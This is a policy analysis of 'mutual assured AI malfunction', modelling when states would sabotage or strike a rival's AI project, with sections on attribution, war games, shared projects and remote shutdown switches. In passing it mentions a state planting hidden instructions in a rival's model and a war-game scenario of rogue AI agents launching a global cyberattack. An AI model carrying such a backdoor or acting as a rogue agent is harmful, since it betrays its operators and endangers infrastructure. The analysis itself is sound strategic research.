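As evidence that such surprises happen, Arnold cites DeepSeek-R1, a model that a Chinese company released in January 2025 after spending much less than American companies had on comparable systems. It surprised senior American officials. The case shows that governments can miss algorithmic progress, but DeepSeek had only come close to the leaders for less money and had not leapt far ahead of them. Delaney thinks a large jump would be surprising because AI progress has been fairly steady. He also mentions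 that many influential people in China doubt that current methods will lead to superintelligence, so even visible progress could surprise China.

Barnett and Scher note that rivals could fairly easily detect and disrupt a very large training run, but might get no early warning if a little extra training could make an existing model dangerous. If systems that can automate AI research already exist, breakout may be quick even with limited computing power. States might then have to delete those systems to make the standoff safe, and verifying the deletion would be hard.

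### How the leader can protect its project

The leader can lower p by improving security, keeping its work secret, spreading training over many sites or putting data centres underground. In the small model, lowering p from 0.8 to 0.5 is worth only 10 to the leader, and lowering it from 0.8 to just above 0.2 is worth almost 25. Just below 0.2, the laggard no longer strikes and the project is worth 50. That last small improvement is worth as much as all the earlier ones together, so a leader that has begun to protect its project has a strong reason to keep going until p falls below 0.2.

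Burying data centres is the most obvious way to protect them from missiles, but Hendrycks and Khoja note that the largest are hard to bury because of their size and the heat they give off. Delaney adds that any defence takes time and money and may give China a chance to catch up.

Dispersed training could be a more serious threat to MAIM in the long run. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue in *Against racing to AGI* that better algorithms, better chips and progress in training models across separate sites will eventually make giant data centres unnecessary. Sabotage could then slow AI development but not stop it permanently. A rival's intelligence services also have more to watch when there are many separate projects. Arnold counts at least a dozen American laboratories working on advanced models, some of them with several sites.

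AI may make secrecy easier. The Modern War Institute essay suggests that advanced AI could help states hide nuclear forces as much as find them, for example by producing better decoys and fake imagery. The same tools could presumably hide an AI project. But hiding a project can lead a rival to attack the wrong site. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe a state that considers firing missiles at a data centre where it wrongly believes a rival is training its most advanced system. The state may make this mistake because the rival has begun to conceal its work.

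The most dangerous period may be while the leader is building its defences. Suppose p is 0.5 now and will be 0.1 when an underground site opens. Striking now leaves the laggard 15 better off than waiting, but striking after the site opens would leave it 5 worse off. A laggard that would have liked to gather more evidence must now decide before the site opens. This is the commitment problem from Fearon's account of preventive war, except that here the coming shift is in the laggard's ability to strike.

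Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a leader confirms its hostile intentions if it hardens its project and rejects demands for transparency despite earlier escalation. That inference is weaker than they suggest, because a leader might do much the same only to protect valuable software from theft or its staff from attack. One answer is to act before anyone has built such defences. Barnett and Scher raise the idea of an early agreement not to put data centres in bunkers or on submarines, and of tracking the location of all AI chips.

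### What AI hacking ability does to p

Most supporters of MAIM hope that cyberattacks will make missiles unnecessary, so how well AI systems can hack directly affects p. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has found that newer models can complete longer and harder hacking tasks than older ones. This suggests that an attacker could search for weaknesses faster and with fewer experts, which would raise p on the lower rungs of the escalation ladder.

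The same ability helps a defender find and repair weaknesses first. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect that a leading AI project might use so many AIs to fix its own software that even a determined state would struggle to break in. The leader may have an advantage because it has the best AI, but an attacker with weaker tools can still break in if the project leaves one flaw open. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say the balance between attack and defence is unknown, and note that few cyberattacks have had a severe effect, even in wars between states with strong cyber forces.

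Tests of hacking skill cannot settle the matter. They usually set tasks that have a solution, often without defenders watching for the intruder and responding. They also leave out governments' secret tools and the particular defences of an AI company. Most importantly, p depends not only on breaking in but also on how quickly the leader recovers. Suppose better AI doubles the chance of a break-in from 0.4 to 0.8, but only a quarter of break-ins cause a delay that matters. Then p rises from 0.1 to 0.2, which only just reaches the strike threshold.

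Delaney mentions that China might plant hidden instructions in an American model, or merely claim to have done so, and that the United States might then not trust the model with military work. A test of break-ins would miss this effect, which could reduce the leader's gain without delaying its project.

### The right level of security

Barnett and Scher's middle level of security, which keeps thieves out but lets rival states see in and intervene, is at least conceivable today because states have better hackers than criminals do. Specialists grade the security of AI projects on a scale whose top level, 5, is for projects that can withstand the best efforts of leading states. A project somewhat below level 5 might stop criminals but not China or the United States. The gap between criminals and states would shrink if AI gave smaller groups the skills of a state, and it may be hard to aim for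 a particular level of security when nobody knows how good attackers will be next year.

A rival that can spy on a project may also be able to steal from it. *The Manhattan Trap* points out that if espionage is possible, America's adversaries may be able to keep pace with its project. In the small model, if the prospect of theft halves both the leader's gain and the laggard's loss to 50, the two thresholds meet at 0.4 and no strikes occur at any p. This is because the leader has less to gain by racing and the laggard has less to fear. But theft does not reduce the danger of loss of control, and it gives more actors a powerful system. Arnold adds that the leader may not be able to tell whether a spy is checking on its progress or stealing from it, so espionage may itself raise tensions.

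Very strong security creates a different danger. It could leave the laggard with only a missile attack, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum regard as a very unstable threat. Whether the laggard would launch one depends on how much it fears the project. In the invented escalation ladder from the discussion of MAIM, an open cyberattack had p = 0.6 and c = 15, and a missile attack had p = 0.9 and c = 60. Suppose better security cuts p to 0.1 for every kind of sabotage short of missiles.

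| Laggard's loss if the project succeeds (D) | Best option before the improvement | Best option afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | Open cyberattack, a gain of 15 over waiting | No strike that improves on waiting |
| 200 | Open cyberattack, a gain of 45 over waiting | Missile attack, a gain of 30 over waiting |

The same defences can end a rival's attacks or, if the rival is frightened enough, lead it to use missiles instead of a cyberattack. A leader that does not know how frightened its rival is cannot tell which will happen. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that the situation can become unstable even if only some rivals lose their covert options, since a state with weak cyber forces may see an overt attack as its only way to survive.

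### Two opposite sets of policies

Delaney lists policies for people who prefer MAIM to an American race to superintelligence, and others for people with the opposite preference. Each policy changes at least one quantity in the small model.

| Preference | Policy | Main effect in the model |
|---|---|---|
| MAIM | Build data centres in remote places, away from critical military and civilian infrastructure | Lowers c and h |
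| MAIM | Do not aim for level 5 security | Raises p for cyberattacks and makes q easier to estimate |
| MAIM | Make China more aware of, and more concerned about, the risks of a race | Raises China's estimate of D |
| MAIM | Prepare war plans for halting a rival's AI development | Raises p and may lower c |
| American race | Harden data centres in advance and invest in dispersed training | Lowers p |
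| American race | Give China credible reasons to believe that the United States will not crush it | Lowers China's estimate of D |
| American race | Commit credibly to severe retaliation for sabotage | Raises c |

The third policy would be a strange one for an American government to adopt, because it would teach a rival to fear American companies. It makes sense only if one thinks an unopposed race would be worse for the United States too. Remote sites can make strikes more likely, because strikes there cost less and do less damage.

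Suppose a government mixes the two sets, hardening its data centres enough to lower p from 0.8 to 0.5 while its officials speak openly of dominating China. The laggard would then have more reason to strike, and the leader would no longer have a reason to stop.

Delaney also recommends some measures regardless of one's view of MAIM. He wants more research on verification, so that governments could enforce a pause if they decide they want one, and more research on making AI safe, so that any pause could be shorter. He also wants the American government to take AI risks more seriously and monitor its own companies more closely. Verification is the most relevant of these to detection, because only it would let a leader prove to its rival that a large data centre is harmless.

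## What a strike costs the attacker

Several of the policies on Delaney's lists work by changing the strike cost. To see how much such measures matter, it helps to split c into two parts:

c = k + rW

Here k is the strike's direct cost, which the laggard bears even if the leader doesn't fight back. The strike leads to war with probability r, and the laggard would lose W in that war.

### Direct costs and the risk of war

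If a cyberattack reveals the weakness it used, the laggard may lose access that took years to gain. If China attacked American AI companies, it could also lose trade, goodwill and the American-designed chips its own projects need.

A strike could also deprive the attacker of a project worth copying. Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, suggests that China might prefer to be a "fast follower", letting American companies reach AGI first, spying on them and then putting the technology to better use.

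Suppose that k = 5 and W = 500, with qD = 50 as before.

| Risk of war (r) | Strike cost (c) | Strike threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 0.2 |
| 5% | 30 | 0.6 |
| 9% | 50 | 1 |
| 10% | 55 | None: the laggard never strikes |

The c of 10 in most earlier examples corresponds to a 1% risk of war. Each further percentage point raises the threshold for striking by 0.1, because r multiplies a very large loss. At a 5% risk, the laggard strikes if its chance of success is above 0.6, and at 10% it wouldn't strike even if success were certain.

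Governments have little basis for judging whether the risk that a strike leads to war is 5% or 10%. No state has yet openly attacked a nuclear-armed rival's AI project, and even a fair number of cases would not settle the matter. The chance of ten comparable strikes all passing without war is about 60% if each carries a 5% risk and 35% if each carries a 10% risk, a ratio of less than two to one. The ratio would not reach ten to one until 43 strikes had passed without war.

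The size of the loss is just as uncertain. If the laggard expects a war to be nuclear and sets the loss, W, at 5,000, a 0.9% risk of war is enough to rule out every strike.

The two sides may also disagree about r. Suppose p is 0.8, the laggard puts the risk of war at 2%, and the leader believes the laggard puts it at 10%. The leader expects no strike, so it races. At a 2% risk, the laggard's c is only 15, so it strikes. The leader ends up with −5 and the laggard with −25, though both would have got 0 if the leader had known the laggard's estimate.

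### Why the cheaper steps may be the weaker ones

Both parts of the cost change along the escalation ladder. The next table splits up the invented costs from the discussion of MAIM.

| Rung | p | k | r | c | Laggard's gain over waiting | Gain if every r doubles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covert sabotage | 0.3 | 2.5 | 0.5% | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| Open cyberattack | 0.6 | 5 | 2% | 15 | 15 | 5 |
| Missile attack | 0.9 | 10 | 10% | 60 | −15 | −65 |

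The risk of war makes up half the cost of covert sabotage and five-sixths of the cost of a missile attack. With the other rungs unchanged, a missile attack becomes the laggard's best option only if its risk of war is below 4%.

Counting the harm war would do to the leader changes one of the earlier results. Without that harm, a leader that expected an open cyberattack still got 5 from racing, so the threat didn't deter it. If war would lower the leader's payoff by 500, a 2% risk of war lowers its expected payoff from racing by 10, to −5, and the leader holds back. The laggard doesn't need to threaten war outright, because the risk that its cyberattack would escalate to war is enough to deter the leader.

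If every risk of war doubles, the laggard's best option becomes covert sabotage. This leaves the leader with about 15 from racing, so it races and accepts the sabotage. The greater danger of war makes the laggard more cautious, which makes the leader more willing to race.

In reality, p and r probably do rise together. Mueller observes that attacks small or subtle enough to conceal may have more limited effects. He adds that crippling the large American AI sector with physical attacks would take more than a few small strikes with low casualties. There may be exceptions, such as a hidden flaw in something that every site relies on, but the leader has a strong incentive to look for those first.

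Low-cost attacks are also hard to prevent through better defences. As Mueller points out, even a very small chance of success may justify an attack that costs almost nothing. In the table, covert sabotage is worthwhile at any p above 0.1.

The risk of war may also rise sharply at some point on the ladder. Mueller is certain that attacks below some threshold carry little or no risk of a nuclear response, but he expects that nobody, including the state under attack, will know in advance exactly where that threshold lies. Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons when Ukraine attacked its airfields in June 2025 with drones smuggled deep into the country, which suggests that the threshold can be high. But the two countries were already at war, and a first attack on a nuclear power's homeland in peacetime might provoke a very different response.

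### Whether the leader would retaliate

A strike leads to war only if somebody decides to fight. Mueller thinks there is strong historical evidence that wars do not start by accident, so r is largely a guess about the leader's choice. The leader would make that choice after losing its project, which a war wouldn't bring back.

Retaliation in kind, against the laggard's own AI project, is the easiest threat to believe. It may also benefit the leader by keeping the laggard from overtaking it. But the laggard has less to lose than the leader. *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage*, by the RAND researchers Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), compares the exchange to the laggard giving up a rook for a queen. If the laggard values its own project at 20 and is 90% sure of losing it, the expected loss adds only 18 to c.

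A threat of war adds as much if the laggard thinks there is a 3.6% chance that the leader will carry it out. Nuclear threats can therefore work even when their credibility is in doubt. Mueller argues that punishment would probably have to go beyond the laggard's AI sector, and that limited punishments need more credibility because they do less harm. To make threats more credible, he mentions public commitments that would be embarrassing to abandon, and placing likely targets near civilian populations so that an attack is more likely to escalate. The second measure contradicts Hendrycks and colleagues' advice to build data centres far from cities. It would deter strikes better but make any strike that still happened much worse.

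#### Nuclear weapons and advanced AI

Fearon's chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues bears on both W and D. If advanced AI cannot reliably disarm a nuclear power, the leader can still retaliate with nuclear weapons after any strike, so W stays very large. The laggard can also rely on its own arsenal for protection, so D is smaller than supporters of MAIM assume. With r at 5% and D reduced from 100 to 60, the laggard would only break even, even if the strike were certain to succeed.

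Fearon's example is North Korea, which has 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy. Its nuclear weapons make it quite safe from invasion, and the United States, despite its huge advantage, has not been able to coerce it into stopping its nuclear programme. Fearon concludes that the chance of a decisive advantage from AGI is too small to justify intensive arms racing or preemptive attacks.

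According to Fearon, nuclear weapons turn serious conflicts from wrestling matches, which the stronger side wins, into auctions, in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more may win even if it is weaker.

A laggard's threat could be more credible if the laggard believes its survival is at stake and the leader would lose only a promising project, because the leader may then back down after a strike. But an attack on the leader's territory could make the leader care much more, since it would also worry about later attacks.

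Fearon expects nuclear war to become more likely the more intensely both sides care about an issue. Suppose the laggard fears superintelligence twice as much, so that D rises from 100 to 200, and the leader also values it more. If this raises the risk of war from 5% to 15%, the strike threshold rises from 0.6 to 0.8. If the risk rises only to 10%, the threshold falls from 0.6 to 0.55. So it's unclear whether strikes would become more or less likely if both sides cared more about superintelligence.

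Fearon also discusses AI's effect on cyber warfare. A state that suspects its rival has penetrated its military systems can't be sure that any complicated operation will go as planned. He thinks this worry could mildly favor peace if both sides had it. The worry would apply especially to a large coordinated strike, and hardly at all to a single act of sabotage.

He acknowledges that AI could harm nuclear stability. States that fear for their arsenals might hide or disperse weapons in ways that create new dangers, and in an intense crisis each side might fear that the other is about to strike first.

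### The RAND critiques and the reply on escalation

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr argue that MAIM would make war more likely because nobody could tell when a rival's AI had become dangerous. Each side would watch the other with "an intensity verging on paranoia", which could create a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". In this report's terms, r is high partly because a government that expects an attack at any moment may treat a minor incident as the start of one.

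Michael Mazarr develops the critique in his later essay, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, which claims that only nuclear weapons could hit hundreds of targets. If so, a strike large enough to work would itself be a nuclear attack. Then r would be close to 1 and c would be close to W, which in the example is ten times the laggard's expected loss from waiting.

This conclusion assumes that the laggard must hit hundreds of targets. Mazarr does not derive that number, and the simulation of attacks on computing power used a conservative count of several dozen targets near the end of development. Covert sabotage or an attack on chip production could involve far fewer. His argument is strongest against the threat to openly destroy a rival's whole AI sector. It applies less to less escalatory attacks, where the main doubt is whether the damage would last.

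Mazarr also argues that a state that reached superintelligence before being struck could prevent the strike altogether. The laggard's cost of striking would then jump when its evidence became conclusive. A laggard that believes this has a reason to strike on weak evidence, and Mazarr worries about this instability.

He thinks MAIM gets the logic of the Cold War backwards, because nuclear peace depended on neither side being able to launch a successful first strike, whereas MAIM depends on the constant threat of one.

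He proposes replacing MAIM with "Resilient Equilibrium", in which the United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI progress. The United States would also improve its intelligence about rivals and keep up in AI development. Above all, it would make its AI sector and wider society more resilient and preserve many ways to retaliate. These measures would lower p and raise c.

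In the small model, the leader always races if c is high enough. Mazarr can accept this because he expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps, at different times in different fields, so that no single advance would let one country dominate. If he is right, D is modest and the laggard can tolerate the race. If superintelligence comes suddenly, his strategy would remove much of the pressure on the leader to stop. Promises not to attack would also be least believable then, because the laggard would have the most to fear.

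#### The risk of war without MAIM

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that such dangers come from the race itself, and this argument applies to the risk of war too. They consider escalation unavoidable if states are rational and there are no cooperative measures. Countries with weak AI programmes, such as Russia, might even prefer open preventive war if they lost hope of sabotaging their rivals' projects or stealing their best models.

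If they are right, the cost of a strike should include only the war risk it adds. Suppose a strike carries a 10% risk of war, but waiting carries a 6% risk because the race continues. The strike adds only 4 percentage points, so c is 25 instead of 55 and the threshold is 0.5. A laggard that would never strike if waiting were safe may therefore strike when waiting also risks war.

None of this shows that MAIM reduces the risk of war. The escalation ladders and inspections that Hendrycks and Khoja recommend might reduce it, but rivals preparing to attack each other's data centres might raise the background risk. If that risk rose by 2 points, each side would lose another 10 on average, even if the threats worked and nobody struck.

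Hendrycks and Khoja also reject Rehman and colleagues' charge that threatening sabotage is "unilateral and coercive". They regard sabotage as self-defence and apply those words instead to the pursuit of total dominance through superintelligence. They expect international norms to change as governments come to understand the danger, and attackers to find it easier to justify a strike at home and abroad. They note that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd to many people in 1930.

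Such a change would lower the diplomatic part of k, but this alone would matter little, because the risk of war accounts for most of the cost of all but the mildest strikes. With r at 5%, eliminating k would lower the threshold only from 0.6 to 0.5. The change would matter more if the public there accepted that the leader's project had provoked the attack, because the leader might then be less likely to retaliate, though a government under attack seems unlikely to encourage that view.

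### When nobody is sure who attacked

A laggard may hope to avoid retaliation by hiding its part in a strike. If the leader identifies the attacker only half the time, the risk of retaliation roughly halves. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2018) shows that this calculation leaves out how potential attackers affect one another.

In their model, at most one of several potential attackers gets a chance to attack a defender. Each attacker knows how much it would gain from an attack, and loses 1 if the defender retaliates against it. The defender sees a signal that may point to the wrong state, suggest an attack that never happened, or miss a real one. Retaliating against the culprit gives the defender y, which is less than 1, while retaliating against an innocent state gives it y − 1, which is a loss. The defender therefore retaliates only if it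 believes the probability that it has the right state is above 1 − y.

Suppose the United States is the defender, with y = 0.3, so it retaliates only if it is more than 70% sure who attacked. A data centre fails, and the evidence is three times as likely if China attacked as if Russia did. If the two are equally prone to attack, there is a 75% chance that China is responsible, and the United States retaliates. If Russia becomes twice as prone to attack, the same evidence implies only a 60% chance that China is responsible, so the United States does nothing. China is now less likely to face retaliation if it attacks. As Baliga and colleagues put it, other attackers can "hide behind" an aggressive one, so when one state becomes more aggressive, they all do.

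Better detection without better attribution can weaken deterrence. Suppose American sensors detect every Chinese attack and miss every Russian one. Any attack they detect must be Chinese, so the United States retaliates. New sensors then detect Russian attacks as well but can't distinguish them from Chinese ones. If the two countries are equally likely to attack, the United States is only 50% sure who was responsible for each attack and never retaliates.

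Better identification alone can also backfire. Suppose China is the only possible attacker, and there are 40 Chinese attacks and 12 harmless faults that look suspicious. If 8 attacks leave clear proof, the other 32 look just like the faults, so a suspicious event without proof is an attack about 73% of the time, and the United States retaliates after every such event. If better forensics gives clear proof of 20 attacks, that figure falls to about 63%, and the United States no longer retaliates without proof. China's chance of escaping punishment for an attack rises from zero to a half.

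Baliga and colleagues find that improving detection and identification together strengthens deterrence, as does reducing false alarms. A defender that can commit in advance also deters better, but it may do best by promising less retaliation after some signals, because when fewer states attack, a larger share of suspicious events are innocent.

Investigators can blame the wrong country for a cyberattack. In 1998, while the United States was preparing for possible military action in Iraq, intruders stole sensitive data from American military networks. Investigators first blamed Iraq, but the culprits were two 16-year-olds in San Francisco and an 18-year-old Israeli. According to American authorities, Russian military intelligence used North Korean internet addresses when it attacked the Pyeongchang Winter Olympics, to cast suspicion on North Korea.

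A laggard can also be blamed for someone else's sabotage, in which case striking adds less to its risk of war. Suppose being blamed brings a 10% risk of war, and a laggard that strikes has a 50% chance of being blamed. If it would face no blame otherwise, striking adds 5 percentage points to its risk of war, and c is 30. If it already has a 20% chance of being blamed for someone else's attack, striking adds only 3 percentage points, so c is 20 and the threshold falls from 0.6 to 0.4.

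The model fits AI sabotage imperfectly. It assumes that the defender always benefits from retaliating against the true culprit, which may be false if the culprit has nuclear weapons. It also assumes that one attacker doesn't care whether another attacks. In an AI race, a Russian strike that stopped an American project would give China most of what it wanted without China having to strike, so a more aggressive Russia might lead China to wait. On the other hand, some states might welcome a war between the United States and China. Baliga and colleagues briefly consider a provocateur that benefits when the defender punishes someone else, and find that including one strengthens their results when there are two potential attackers.

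### What games show about leaders' choices

All these calculations assume that governments weigh small probabilities consistently, but they may not. A government that treated any risk of war below 5% as zero would count only k and might strike at p = 0.2. Another might refuse to run any risk of nuclear war.

Leaders' beliefs about AI probably matter as much as their attitude to risk. According to RAND research quoted in the newsletter Import AI, a preventive attack is most likely if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect these changes to come quickly and the country that gets there first to keep its advantage.

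RAND has also developed Breakwater, a game in which the United States and China compete for advanced AI and may use cyberattacks, military force or other hostile acts against each other's AI sectors. RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) lists the questions behind the game: when competitors would resort to preventive action, how beliefs about the course and timing of AI development affect their willingness to take risks, and what makes the rivalry more or less stable.

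Breakwater can bring out motives that a formal model omits, because players have to argue with their own side and react to moves they did not expect. But RAND describes its findings from the early plays as initial observations and hypotheses. An essay in the defence magazine War on the Rocks distinguishes exploratory games from analytic ones, which designers control like experiments and run often enough to test specific hypotheses. If players launched a strike in two games out of ten, for example, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 56%. Even a precise rate would describe the behaviour of players who know that no real city is at risk.

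RAND's *Infinite Potential* games included seven two-hour sessions between June 2025 and April 2026 in which China exploited American discontent about AI and then moved on to physical attacks on AI infrastructure. The players, who included former federal officials, struggled to decide who was responsible and how to respond quickly enough to be useful. In another scenario in the series, a simulated National Security Council faced a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents, and attribution was again a key need. Slow attribution would lower r for a covert attacker, but it would also lengthen the period in which the victim might blame the wrong state.

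Even when each side knows who is acting, it may misread what the other intends. *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability* (Swaine, 2026) describes a closed-door crisis simulation in which the American team thought it was signalling restraint, but the Chinese team saw preparations for combat. This is only one simulation, but it is directly relevant to the lower rungs of the escalation ladder. A laggard that launches a limited cyberattack as a warning may put r at 2%, while the leader takes the attack as the start of a war.

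## How strike feasibility changes the case for a shared project

Threats of sabotage can go wrong even when both sides mean well, so the leader and the laggard may look for an arrangement that needs fewer of them. Fearon noted that a rising state may gain by giving away some of its new strength. It could do that through a shared project, an AI project that rival states own, govern or benefit from together. Whether either side would join depends on its fallback, which is what it can expect without an agreement. Both fallbacks depend on a strike's success probability p and cost c, so the possibility of a strike affects the terms of a deal even if nobody launches one.

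### What the leader would concede

Suppose that a shared project in the small model would be worth 60 in total to the two sides, after allowing for the chance that it fails. This number is invented, like the others, which remain q = 0.5, D = G = 100, h = 15 and c = 10.

If a strike's probability of success is p = 0.1, the laggard would not strike, and the fallback payoffs without a shared project are 50 for the leader and −50 for the laggard. The leader joins only if it keeps at least 50 of the project's total value of 60, so it would concede at most 10, or about 17%. At p = 0.5 the laggard would strike, and the fallbacks are 10 for the leader and −35 for the laggard. The leader would then concede up to 50, or about 83%. At p = 0.8 the threat of a strike stops the race, both fallbacks are 0, and the leader would accept any positive share.

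These are upper limits, and the laggard may get much less. At p = 0.1 it would join even if it got nothing, because 0 is better than −50. Its actual share depends on how well each side bargains. Modelers often assume for simplicity that the two sides split the gain from agreeing equally. At p = 0.5 the fallbacks add up to −25, so the gain from agreeing is 85. The laggard then gets its fallback of −35 plus half the gain, or −35 + 42.5 = 7.5.

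| Success probability | Leader's fallback | Laggard's fallback | Most the leader would concede | Laggard's payoff if they split the gain equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50 | −50 | 10 (17%) | −20 |
| Just above 0.2 | 25 | −50 | 35 (58%) | −7.5 |
| 0.5 | 10 | −35 | 50 (83%) | 7.5 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 60 (100%) | 30 |

A negative payoff in the last column means that the laggard pays to join, perhaps with money, chips or concessions on other disputes.

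The laggard's bargaining strength at the strike threshold comes from the harm a strike would do to the leader. Just above p = 0.2, a strike leaves the laggard at about −50, almost exactly where waiting would, but it lowers the leader's fallback from 50 to 25. The option to strike can therefore more than triple the share the leader would concede, even though striking barely improves the laggard's outcome.

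A high strike cost removes this advantage. If c rises to 40 at p = 0.5, the laggard no longer strikes, the leader's fallback returns to 50, and the most the leader would concede falls from 83% to 17%. Mazarr's proposals to make American AI more resilient and retaliation more certain would therefore also give the United States less reason to share.

The result at p = 0.1 depends on the value of the shared project. If the project were worth 45, the leader would refuse to join unless the laggard paid it to. If it were worth 100, the leader would concede up to half. The leader's reluctance to share when strikes are infeasible therefore depends on a belief that cooperation would add little to what it could achieve alone. A leader that feared losing control of its own system might be more willing to share, since a slower joint project could be safer.

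#### When the alternative is restraint

When a strike would succeed with probability p = 0.8, both sides hold back, so a shared project has to be better than building nothing. Suppose the risk of losing control makes the project worth −10 in total. At p = 0.8 the two sides should reject it and keep holding back. At p = 0.5 they would prefer it to a race that ends in a strike (−25 in total), although paying the leader to stop would be better still. States that fear a strike may therefore accept a joint project that neither would choose if both could wait.

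#### Early and late agreements

Advocates of early cooperation often argue that governments will recognise the moment AI becomes decisive only after it has passed, so some may attack before it arrives. In the small model, the laggard has another reason to want an early deal.

In the earlier example of a growing project, p falls from 0.5 to 0.2 while q rises from 0.25 to 0.9. If the value of the shared project rises in proportion to q, it grows from 30 to 108. Early on, the threat of sabotage deters the leader, so both sides have a fallback of 0, and an equal split of the gains from sharing gives the laggard 15. In the last year, the leader's fallback is 57 and the laggard's is −82, so an equal split of the gains leaves the laggard with −15.5. A leader that expects to get through the early period without being deterred therefore has a reason to delay talks.

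### Why a member might leave

The same comparison applies after the project begins. Suppose the two sides split the 60 evenly, so the leader expects 30. If it can move chips and staff to a hidden site where p is only 0.1, its fallback is 50 again, so it does better by leaving.

Whether the leader gives in to this temptation depends on the chance of detection. If the laggard notices the departure while p is still 0.8, it strikes, and the leader gets −5. The leader therefore stays only if it thinks the laggard has at least a 36% chance of noticing. If the leader had agreed to keep only 10, that chance would have to be about 73%. A deal that gives the laggard more therefore needs better monitoring.

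Working on the shared project could also make leaving it more attractive. If the leader learns enough that a project of its own would have a 0.9 chance of success, an undetected departure is worth 90. With an even split, the chance of detection now has to be at least 69% to deter it from leaving. The risk of departure is greatest near the end, when members know the most and a hidden project needs the least time. A laggard that has learned enough may also leave.

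Fearon's model of preventive war raises a similar problem. In the earlier example, fighting now was worth 5 to the declining state. A permanent half share of the disputed benefits would also be worth 5, just enough to prevent war, but once the rising state was stronger, it would have no reason to give the declining state more than 0.1 per period. A shared project solves the problem only if something keeps the leader from taking back its concessions.

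### Selling shares in the leader's project

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposes a system in which one or more companies develop AGI, people and governments around the world can buy their shares, and the host country regulates them. He thinks the situation in mid-2025 already roughly resembled this. Rivals such as China could also invest, perhaps up to a limit of 20% for any one country, which he hopes would give them an alternative to "desperate acts of sabotage".

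Shares in the project reduce both the laggard's loss and the leader's gain if it succeeds. Suppose the laggard's investors own 20% of the project and their government counts their profits as its own. D and G both fall from 100 to 80, the strike threshold rises from 0.2 to 0.25, and the deterrence threshold falls from 0.7 to about 0.63. The range in which strikes happen narrows, but it disappears only when the laggard owns half of the project, far more than Bostrom's limit.

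This approach has an advantage when strikes are infeasible. At p = 0.1 the leader would give away very little, but it may still be willing to sell because it would be paid. Bostrom's case therefore does not depend on sabotage being a serious threat. He also values the plan for other reasons, such as spreading profits more widely than a nationalised American project would.

The main weakness is that dividends may not compensate a government for losing its security. If the laggard fears domination, D may hardly change. Voting rights could help, but in Bostrom's example, only citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI, and key parties such as founders, can hold the shares with the most votes. Those shares have 1,000 votes each, while ordinary shares have one. If the 1,000-vote shares made up 1% of all shares and the rest were ordinary, a country that owned a fifth of the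 company in ordinary shares would have less than 2% of the votes.

Bostrom accepts that a rival that had invested heavily and trusted the United States to respect its property might still continue its own project, because it would worry about depending on foreign technology. He expects the shares to make its efforts somewhat smaller or less urgent at most. He can imagine a rival abandoning its project if it became overwhelmingly clear that racing carried an extremely high risk of catastrophe. In the small model, such a risk would make even the laggard's own success unattractive, so the laggard would stop mainly out of fear, and its investment would be a smaller reason.

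He also compares his plan with intergovernmental projects. Intelsat, a satellite consortium that weighted members' votes by their investment and use, did not stop the Soviet Union from building a rival system with other socialist countries. A laboratory modelled on CERN, the European physics centre, might be fairer and more acceptable to the great powers, but it would recruit staff from many countries, which would make theft of code or models hard to prevent. A member that can copy the work also has less reason to stay, because it has a better fallback if it leaves.

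### Keeping a way to stop the shared project

Bostrom worries that the host government might seize the company once it became valuable enough. He suggests several protections, including putting some data centres in other countries and giving foreign governments a joint way to shut the data centres down. Each participating country would hold a cryptographic key and regularly send the data centres a signed message, and they would keep running only while enough messages arrived.

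In the small model, a switch that lets members stop the project is a strike with a very low cost to the attacker. Suppose the host expects 30 from the shared project and 50 from seizing it, and the switch does no physical damage. If the switch works with probability p, seizure is worth (1 − p) × 50, so the host does not seize the project if p is above 40%. A cooperative deal can therefore be more stable if the members keep such a switch.

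Some advocates of international control would concentrate most of the world's advanced computing power at a few sites under an international organisation, with remote switches that a minority of members, perhaps 30%, could use together. The sites would be far from cities, and states could attack them as a last resort. The plan depends on strikes remaining feasible, because it relies on the threat of strikes to keep members, and the organisation itself, from abusing their power.

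Choosing how many countries must agree to use the switch involves a trade-off. Suppose each of nine countries has a 0.5 probability of voting to stop a project that broke the rules and a 0.1 probability of voting to stop a harmless one.

| Countries needed to stop the project | Chance of stopping a real violation | Chance of stopping a harmless project |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 9 | 91% | 5% |
| 6 of 9 | 25% | Less than 0.01% |

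Bostrom's own example is close to the second row, since it takes two-thirds of the countries to halt the data centres. The first row is better at catching violations, but it lets three members halt the project to demand a larger share. The votes in this example are independent, but real governments would consult their allies. A bloc of three friendly states could therefore make the risk at the lower threshold much higher than 5%.

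The switch stops a member from taking over the shared site, but it works only on chips that the organisation knows about, so a member that builds a hidden site still has a fallback of 50. Supporters expect to track advanced chips from the few factories that make them. Tracking would become harder if better algorithms meant that fewer chips were enough to be dangerous.

### Promising not to use the advantage

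The leader could instead keep its project and try to make it less frightening. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival ("trample" them). Patell and Guest claim only that this strategy deserves comparison with others, not that it is the best.

Restraint works by lowering D. If the laggard expects to lose 125 if the leader tramples it and nothing otherwise, and thinks the chance of trampling is 80%, D is 100. At p = 0.5, the laggard stops wanting to strike once D is below 40, which happens when it thinks the chance of trampling is below 32%. At p = 0.8, the chance must be below 20%. Neither case requires complete trust, and Patell and Guest make the same point without numbers. They add that adversaries will probably doubt whether a decisive advantage is possible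 and whether the United States is about to get one, so less reassurance may be enough.

A promise is still hard to believe when it concerns a future in which the leading country is far more powerful. Patell and Guest argue that a penalty that seems large today may be trivial to a country with superintelligence, and that its leaders may change their aims or be replaced as domination becomes possible.

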